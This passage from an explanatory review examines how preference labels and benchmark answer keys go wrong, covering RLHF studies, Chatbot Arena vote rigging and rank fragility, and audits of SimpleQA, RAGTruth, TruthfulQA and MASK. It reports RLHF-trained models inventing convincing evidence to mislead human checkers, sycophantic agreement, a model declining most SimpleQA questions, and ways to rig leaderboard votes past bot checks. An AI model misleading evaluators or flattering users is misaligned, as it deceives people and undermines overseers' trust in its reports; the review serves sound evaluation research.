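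With the first of these rewards, the readers' overall error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent, worse than chance. The readers used the full three minutes both times, so they weren't trying less hard. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original study's training code. The code cut the passages so short that, according to GPT-4o, about 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model's input did not include the passage, so the model could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

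Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward, a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they kept the newer language model but cut the passages short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the tests on people or rerun the other two settings. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but think the reported effects are probably greatly overstated.

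The original result is therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but better evidence of what can happen when whoever supplies the reward can't check the answer, as with 40 per cent of the pairs in the earlier example. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of answers received the evaluators' top rating, but unverified claims, empty rhetoric and selectively misleading true statements all became more common on a shopping benchmark.

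### Rankings built from public votes

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how Chatbot Arena uses the same kind of choice to rank models. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It then fits the Bradley–Terry formula to all the votes, giving one score per model instead of one per answer.

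Chatbot Arena doesn't pay its visitors or check that they read the answers before voting. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, took 55,000 of its votes on 64 models and replaced some with random ones. They tracked three models, which together appeared in less than 10 per cent of the data. Replacing 10 per cent of the votes moved two of the three by five places, one up and one down. Random votes pull win rates in every matchup towards 50 per cent and shouldn't favour any model in the long run, so these moves mostly show how few votes separated the mid-ranked models.

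Strategic votes are more dangerous because they all push in the same direction. Zhao and colleagues tested this with three models, and each rose by at least four places when it was given 10 per cent of the votes. A program could recognise a model's answers well enough to know when to vote for it. The researchers also got 100 scripted queries past the live site's bot checks, casting only tie votes to avoid skewing the results.

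*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that a few hundred well-chosen votes could improve a model's rank in a copy of the system containing about 1.7 million real votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists safeguards such as limits on votes per IP address, but warns that telling developers when testing begins and under what alias may make manipulation easier.

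In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes was enough. In both, a version of GPT-4 had lost to a model ranked below 40th, and without those losses the GPT-4 version would have moved from second to first.

| Ranking | Who judged | Votes removed to change the leader | Share of votes |
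|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Public | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Search Arena | Public | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

The result on MT-bench may have been sturdier because the leading models were further apart, rather than because experts did the judging, since that test also had carefully written questions and only six models. Rankings can be fragile even without careless voters. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team. A first place on Chatbot Arena that depends on two votes is almost no evidence of which model is better.

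Filtering out voters who disagree with others wouldn't solve the problem, because careful voters can disagree about as much as careless ones. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science undergraduates clear guidelines and unlimited time to compare answers to open-ended questions, and the students' chance-corrected agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27.

### Adjusting votes for length and tone

The team that runs Chatbot Arena has tried to separate what an answer says from how it looks. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley–Terry formula. For length, they calculated

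*z* = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

and let the votes determine how much reward *z* was worth. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens barely differ on this measure (0.02), while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ a lot (0.33). They treated headings, bold text and lists similarly.

Length mattered far more than formatting. Controlling for both dropped GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models of the time, and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B. Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added controls for emojis and emotional tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time. Controlling for tone lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, but raised Claude 3.7.

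Neither adjustment came from an experiment that varied only style. A long answer may be better because it explains its reasoning, in which case adjusting for length removes credit for some real merit. The adjustments also can't help when two answers have the same length and tone and voters believe the false one.

### Which remedies work on shared errors

People usually defend cheap preference data by saying that errors average out in a large sample, which is true if the errors are independent. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a simulation in which 33.6 per cent of 300,000 preference labels were wrong. The reward still improved with more comparisons roughly as predicted, though the paper suggests that noisy labels may need more data before the trend is clear. If 20 per cent of labels are flipped at random, detecting the shrunken gap takes about 2.8 times as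 many comparisons, according to the formula given earlier.

Noise-tolerant training tries to correct for the flips. If the developers know the flip rate, they can use the Rogan–Gladen correction here too. In the first example, it gives (0.68 − 0.20) / 0.60, which recovers the original 80 per cent. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes versions of this training that estimate each rater's reliability and can even make use of a rater who consistently answers in reverse. However, these versions would fit the choices equally well if they reversed every reward and treated reliable raters as answering in reverse, and vice versa. Developers therefore need other evidence, such as items with known answers, to establish which raters to trust.

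The following table applies several remedies to the two invented examples. Positive numbers mean that the true answer has the higher reward.

| Remedy | Gap with 20% random flips | Gap with shared error on 40% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.75 | −0.20 |
| Ten times as many comparisons | +0.75 | −0.20 |
| Correcting for a 20% flip rate | +1.39 | −0.34 |
| Majority vote of five raters | +1.45 | +0.15 |
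| Raters who can check every pair | +0.75 | +1.10 |

More data makes each estimate more precise but doesn't shift it, and correcting for randomly flipped labels worsens the error that raters share. The apparent improvement from majority voting comes only from better labels on pairs that raters could already check. The false answer still wins on all the other pairs. The last row assumes that the new raters are right 75 per cent of the time on pairs that the original raters couldn't check.

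Developers can also target a shared error once they know what it is. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the wordier or vaguer version was marked as worse, which cut the reward models' disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the earlier example, a penalty of 0.20 would stop training from making the false answer more common, but the model would still give it half the time. The penalty also requires software that can detect agreement and identify false beliefs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that wordiness and formatting habits are easier to detect and correct than sycophancy.

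For questions with a definite answer, developers can replace the rater's choice with a check, such as an answer key, a proof checker or a set of tests for a program. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. Such checks remove the raters' shared errors, but they have to be thorough. The programming reward in the main experiment was also automatic, but it used only the two simplest tests, so a program could earn full reward and still be wrong.

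Many factual questions can't be checked automatically. For these, experts can compare the answers, or lay raters can compare them with the relevant evidence in front of them. Both methods address shared error directly, provided the experts don't share a mistake of their own and the evidence is sound. Expert comparisons are expensive, but a pilot like the one described earlier can show which kinds of question need them.

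Using a language model as the judge is cheaper, but it can introduce the same bias. The model judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the flattering answer about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people. In the Meta study, a small model trained on scoring rules that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained on rules that played those values down. Scoring rules should therefore explicitly give credit for correcting a user's mistake.

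## What audits of factuality and honesty benchmarks have found

The truthfulness benchmarks that developers cite most often usually got their labels from hired contractors, trained annotators or researchers, not from an open crowd. Auditors have found wrong labels in these benchmarks too, at rates from about 3 to 25 per cent. Raters made some of these mistakes, but others come from ambiguous questions, facts that have changed, or software that marks correct answers wrong.

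### SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI made it. One hired "AI trainer" wrote each question and answer and linked to a source. A second trainer then answered the question without seeing the first answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched and at least one of four answers from its own models was wrong.

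A third trainer answered 1,000 randomly chosen questions to check the result. A ChatGPT-based grading program marked 56 of these answers as different from the reference, and the researchers read all 56.

| Cause of the mismatch | Answers |
|---|---|
| The grader misjudged a matching answer | 15 |
| The third trainer gave an incomplete answer | 7 |
| The third trainer contradicted their own source | 6 |
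| The question or reference answer was at fault | 28 |

OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) attributes only half of the apparent errors to faults in the benchmark. These faults affected 2.8 per cent of the sample, which the paper rounds to an error rate of about 3 per cent. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be between 2 and 4 per cent.

The most common faults were ambiguous questions, reputable sources that contradicted each other, and questions with more than one right answer. One question asked when an exhibition had shown John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, but the car was on show in both 2014 and 2015. More careful raters would not have fixed that, because the question needed changing.

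The estimate is sound for faults that a third person would notice, because the sample was random and the trainer worked from scratch. It is less informative about errors in the sources, because three people who read the same wrong article will agree with one another. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions.

### What SimpleQA Verified corrected

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut the SimpleQA benchmark to 1,000 questions. The researchers, all at Google, checked the questions themselves with help from language models that could search the web. Most of the 3,326 questions they removed had nothing wrong with their answers. Many repeated another question's topic or source, and others relied on websites whose owners restrict how AI companies use their content. The researchers removed only 145 for ambiguity or conflicting sources.

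Checking labels one by one can't reveal some rater errors, such as writing many similar questions. SimpleQA had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Haas and colleagues suspect that individual raters wrote such batches because of how they were rewarded, but OpenAI didn't release rater IDs that could confirm this. Even if all 119 answers were right, a model that happened to know the dates would gain 2.7 points, about as much as the benchmark's estimated label error.

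The effect of each later step on Gemini 2.5 Pro's score shows which corrections mattered. The score combines the share of all questions the model answered correctly with the share it got right among those it attempted.

| After this step | Questions left | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Removing repeats and restricted sources, balancing topics | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Removing ambiguous questions and conflicting non-numeric answers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
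| Removing conflicting numeric answers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accepting a range of values for numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Removing questions that all the leading models solved | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Removing the 145 doubtful questions raised the score by 2.5 points, and accepting approximate numbers raised it by another 1.9 points. The old grader had, for example, rejected an answer of 2,111,532 visitors to Edinburgh Castle because the reference answer was 2,111,578.

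The 145 doubtful questions were 12 per cent of the 1,218 under review, four times OpenAI's estimate. Both figures can be right. When Haas and colleagues chose between similar questions, they favoured ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all failed, and a wrong reference answer can make every model fail. They also removed questions whose sources conflicted, and a third trainer might never have come across those conflicts.

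The corrected benchmark barely changed the ranking of the 13 models tested. The top five stayed in order. Lower down, DeepSeek R1 passed Claude Opus 4, and o4-mini passed Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost between 3.5 and 4.4 points each, probably because of how the questions were selected rather than because the old labels had inflated their scores. GPT-4o and a close relative of the two Claude models helped select the hard questions, so the new set leans towards questions that those models get wrong.

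The wording of the prompt can matter more than any of this. *SimpleQA Verified*, a page where the research group Epoch AI reports its own runs of the benchmark, describes a change to the prompt in August 2026. Before then, models were given only the question, and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Epoch AI counts only correct answers, so Haiku could not have scored above 18 per cent however much it knew. After Epoch AI told models that a guess was better than no answer, the average refusal rate fell from 15 per cent to under 1 per cent.

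### Label errors in factual-consistency datasets

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, audited four datasets from TRUE, a benchmark for programs that judge whether a text is consistent with a source. Three trained annotators had labeled each item in MNBM and BEGIN, and the majority vote became the original label. Five annotators had judged each item in PAWS. Annotators had written most of the claims in VitaminC to fit a predetermined label.

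The researchers took 160 examples from each dataset and had GPT-4 and PaLM 2 label them, with four differently worded prompts per model. When the models' combined label differed from the original, two of the researchers judged the example without seeing either label, then discussed their disagreements.

| Dataset | Texts | Labels the models disputed | Labels found wrong | Share of disputed labels that were wrong |
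|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | News summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN | Chatbot replies | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC | Claims about Wikipedia text | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

When the models disagreed with the original labels, the labels were right slightly more often overall, so replacing every disputed label with the models' answer would have made the datasets slightly less accurate. But when the models' confidence exceeded 95 per cent, more than two-thirds of the disputed labels were wrong.

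Nahum and colleagues also collected new labels from MTurk for 400 examples, with three workers labelling each. They rejected 49 per cent of the submissions as careless or dishonest. Even among the accepted submissions, chance-corrected agreement was only 0.07. Of the texts that all three workers called consistent, 38 per cent were inconsistent according to both the original and the corrected labels. These results are limited evidence about well-screened crowds, because workers needed only 50 approved tasks and a 97 per cent approval rating, which by then was a weak filter. The researchers say they meant to test ordinary, untrained workers.

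The models did much better, with an F1 of 0.83 against the corrected labels. That figure overstates their accuracy, because the researchers rechecked only the examples where the models disagreed with the original label and assumed the rest were correct. GPT-4's kappa of 0.71 is not directly comparable with the workers' figure, because it measures how consistently one model answers four wordings of the same question, while the workers' figure measures agreement between different people. Agreement between different models was 0.52.

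The corrections had a large effect on measured performance. Nahum and colleagues scored nine systems by ROC AUC, the chance that a system rates a randomly chosen consistent text above a randomly chosen inconsistent one. Four of them moved as follows:

| System | Original labels | Corrected labels | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 3 | 1 |
| Classifier pre-trained on similar tasks | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1 | 2 |
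| PaLM 2 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 6 | 3 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 2 | 8 |

Some of the rise for GPT-4 and PaLM 2 comes from how the labels were corrected. Every corrected label changed from the original answer to the one the two models had jointly given, so their combined accuracy could only go up. But GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral were not used to choose which labels to recheck, and they also gained between 0.09 and 0.11. They may share some of GPT-4's mistakes, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gain.

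DeBERTa-v3 and the pre-trained classifier were the only systems trained on labels from these datasets, and the only two whose scores dropped. The original annotators had often marked consistent texts as inconsistent. Among the mislabelled examples, 58 per cent of the texts were actually consistent, but DeBERTa-v3 classified only 36 per cent as consistent. It had apparently learned to make the same error as the annotators, which raised its score on the original test labels. This is an example, in a real benchmark, of the reversal that Dorner and Hardt's condition allows for.

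### RAGTruth and its re-annotations

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used collection of nearly 18,000 answers that six language models wrote from supplied documents. Its annotators, hired through a professional vendor at $25 an hour, all had a degree in English, communications or a related field. Two of them marked the unsupported words in each answer, and a third review settled large differences. In 91.8 per cent of cases, the two agreed on whether the answer contained an error. If each found errors in 43 per cent of answers, the same rate as in the finished labels, kappa would be about 0.83.

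By the usual standards that is excellent, but the annotators had missed a great deal. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, describe two attempts to label parts of the collection again. In RAGTruth++, two annotators reviewed 408 of the answers independently, and the number of marked errors rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues made the second version, RAGTruth-Enhance, from 2,675 answers in the test set:

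1. A language model checked every answer and flagged 1,546 where it disagreed with the original annotation.
2. Two of the researchers reviewed each flagged answer and discussed their differences.
3. They left the other answers alone, after checking a random 70 and finding more than 98 per cent of them correct.

When the researchers relabelled the answers, they found errors in 1.68 times as many answers as the original annotators had, and 3.1 times as many separate errors. In 676 answers, a quarter of the total, they found at least one error where the original annotators had marked none. This raised the share of answers with an error from a little over a third to about 60 per cent.

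Many of the new errors are small. In one, the source said that an illness had affected 100 people, 95 passengers and five crew, and the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". In another, the model changed a plaintiff's name from Joe Doe to John Doe. The largest group, 39 per cent, are generalisations that go further than the source. Annotators could reasonably disagree about some of those, so part of the increase may come from a stricter standard rather than from oversights.

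Another reason for caution is that the paper gives the same number, 1,546, for the answers the model flagged and for the answers whose new labels differ from the old ones. If that is accurate, the researchers changed the label on every flagged answer they reviewed, while Nahum's reviewers kept the original more than half the time. The researchers may have deferred to the model, or the paper may be using the number loosely.

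Yu and colleagues didn't publish scores on the original labels, so their results can't show how much the corrections changed each detector's score. The results do show that the choice of re-annotation matters. Their own detector, which can run on different language models, scored an F1 of 0.89 on RAGTruth++ with GLM-4.7 and 0.78 with GPT-4o mini. On RAGTruth-Enhance the order reversed, with 0.80 for GLM-4.7 and 0.85 for GPT-4o mini. The two versions cover different answers, which may explain the reversal, but a researcher choosing between those models would reach opposite conclusions depending on which corrected version of the benchmark they used.

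Other researchers still use the original labels. *CORTEX* (June 2026) uses them to test a detector word by word, and *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (September 2026) uses them to score whole answers. In both tests, a detector is marked wrong when it finds an error that the labels missed.

### TruthfulQA and HaluEval

*TruthfulQA* (2021) is a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. The researchers wrote the reference answers themselves rather than crowdsourcing them, and gave a source for each. They estimated that an outside reader might disagree with 2 to 6 per cent of these answers.

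In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) reviewed the benchmark questions that Llama 3.1 405B had failed and found wrong or doubtful reference answers, but they don't say how many are wrong. One reference answer is that there is no strong scientific evidence that kindergarten is crucial for children's development, which later research disputes. The benchmark also has many questions whose answers change with time.

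The grading was a much bigger problem. Most researchers use a multiple-choice version, in which a model's answer is the option it assigns the highest probability. An option can score highest because its tone resembles the model's own style. Bang and colleagues had Llama write full answers and compared them with its multiple-choice results. On more than 200 questions, about a quarter of the benchmark, the multiple-choice method marked Llama wrong when it may have been able to answer correctly. They analysed only one model, so it isn't clear whether fixing the grading would change any rankings.

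TruthfulQA's other grading method uses a version of GPT-3 trained to mark written answers as true or false. It matched human labels on 80 to 96 per cent of answers, depending on which model had written them, and did worst on long answers. It wrongly rejected an answer that joked about the Loch Ness Monster before naming the Atlantic salmon as the loch's largest animal. OpenAI has since withdrawn the model the grader was built on.

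*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026), which adapted the benchmark, found that some of the benchmark's wrong options meant the same thing as each other. The adapted version replaces ten questions and uses new wrong options for seven more.

HaluEval labels most of its texts according to how they were produced, so no rater judged whether those texts were accurate. *Averaging Bias*, described earlier, checked suspect summaries by hand. If those summaries were typical, about one in eight "faithful" labels is wrong. A detector that correctly flagged details absent from the article would lose points on these mislabeled summaries.

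### Questions chosen because models fail them

SimpleQA's makers wanted questions that some model got wrong. This keeps the benchmark hard, but it also favors questions with incorrect reference answers, because correct responses to those questions are marked wrong.

Suppose that 2 per cent of draft questions have a wrong key and that the model used for screening never matches it. If the model answers 80 per cent of the sound questions correctly, then the questions it fails include

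0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.20) = 9%

with a wrong key. If it answers 95 per cent correctly, the figure is 29 per cent. The same care in writing questions therefore produces a worse benchmark as the models used for screening improve.

*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) reports a small audit of TriviaQA, an older set of trivia questions, that fits this pattern. One of the researchers looked up the answers to 25 questions that a model had got right and 25 that it had got wrong. Three reference answers were wrong, all of them for questions the model had got wrong. In another sample of 50 questions that at least one version of the model had answered correctly, every reference answer was right.

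The best-known dispute of this kind concerns Humanity's Last Exam. Academics and other specialists wrote its questions, and the organisers accepted only those that leading models failed. In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation, checked the chemistry and biology answers with an AI literature-search program and then human experts, and reported that many conflicted with published research. The organisers' own review found a lower error rate, though still well above SimpleQA's 3 per cent. Errors got through despite the writers' expertise because the questions were so specialised that reviewers had trouble checking them, and because accepting only questions that models failed favoured those with wrong answers in the key.

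The remedy is to check reference answers again after the screening, when a larger share of them are bad. Haas and colleagues checked sources after most of their screening, but not after the last step, which removed questions that all the leading models solved.

### What human labels add to a test of honesty

A wrong answer key matters less for a test of honesty than for a test of factual accuracy. MASK, described at the start, compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions, and this comparison doesn't use the true answer. If MASK's key had the wrong poverty rate, the benchmark would misgrade the accuracy of a model's belief, but it could still detect that the model had contradicted that belief.

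MASK depends instead on reading the replies correctly. For example, a press release full of qualifications might assert that poverty is below 5 per cent, or merely avoid the subject. MASK uses language models to decide which. People can check these decisions without knowing poverty statistics, as long as they see the proposition and the reply together.

Small reading errors matter most for models that rarely lie. Suppose the reader mistakes 5 per cent of lies for honest replies and 5 per cent of honest replies for lies. A model that lies 20 per cent of the time will appear to lie 23 per cent of the time (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.05), while one that lies 2 per cent of the time will appear to lie 6.8 per cent of the time, more than three times the true rate. An overall agreement rate of 95 per cent with human readers would therefore be good enough for evaluating the first model but nearly useless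 for the second.

Ren and colleagues also tested their measure by asking GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied. It usually answered yes after replies that MASK had counted as lies, and much less often after other replies. This suggests that MASK detects something the model can also identify in its own output. This is weaker evidence than a human check of the readings, because it relies on answers from the model whose honesty is in question.

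Human readers can also judge whether the prompt made it obvious that the model was playing a role. If so, its statement may not have been meant to deceive anyone.

### How to read an audit

A reported error rate is more useful with a breakdown of causes, since each needs a different repair.

| Cause | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Raters missed an error | "100 passengers and 5 crew" in RAGTruth | Search again, then adjudicate |
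| The question has several answers | The year Lennon's car was on show | Rewrite or remove the question |
| The fact has changed | When the latest Summer Olympics took place | Add a date to the question |
| The grader misjudged the answer | Visitor numbers that differed by 46 | Accept a range |
| Raters repeated a topic | 119 questions about Colombian municipalities | Limit questions per rater and topic |

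Only the first and last rows are mainly the raters' doing, and better recruitment would do nothing for the others.

It also matters which labels the auditors looked at. Letting a model pick out suspicious labels is efficient, because nearly half of those that Nahum and colleagues reviewed were wrong. But the overall error rate is

*dp* + (1 − *d*)*q*

where *d* is the share of labels that the model disputes, *p* is the share of disputed labels that are wrong, and *q* is the share of undisputed labels that are wrong. Across Nahum's four datasets, *d* was 28 per cent and *p* was 46 per cent, which gives 13 per cent if *q* is zero. If 5 per cent of the undisputed labels were also wrong, the total would be nearly 17 per cent. Nobody checked them, so the published rates of 6 to 21 per cent are minimums for those samples.

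Measuring *q*, the error rate among undisputed labels, requires checking some of them. Yu and colleagues checked 70 and found at most one mistake, but with so few, the true rate could still be nearly 8 per cent. *RealCompanion* (2026), which tests how well models understand people from long-running conversations, reports a larger check. After a model had audited all 1,533 items, the researchers read 119 that it had not flagged and found no faults in the reference answers. They put the rate of missed faults at no more than about 2.5 per cent.

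If a check of *n* labels finds no errors, the highest plausible error rate is roughly 3/*n*. Showing that fewer than 1 per cent of undisputed labels are wrong therefore requires checking about 300 of them, even if every one is correct.
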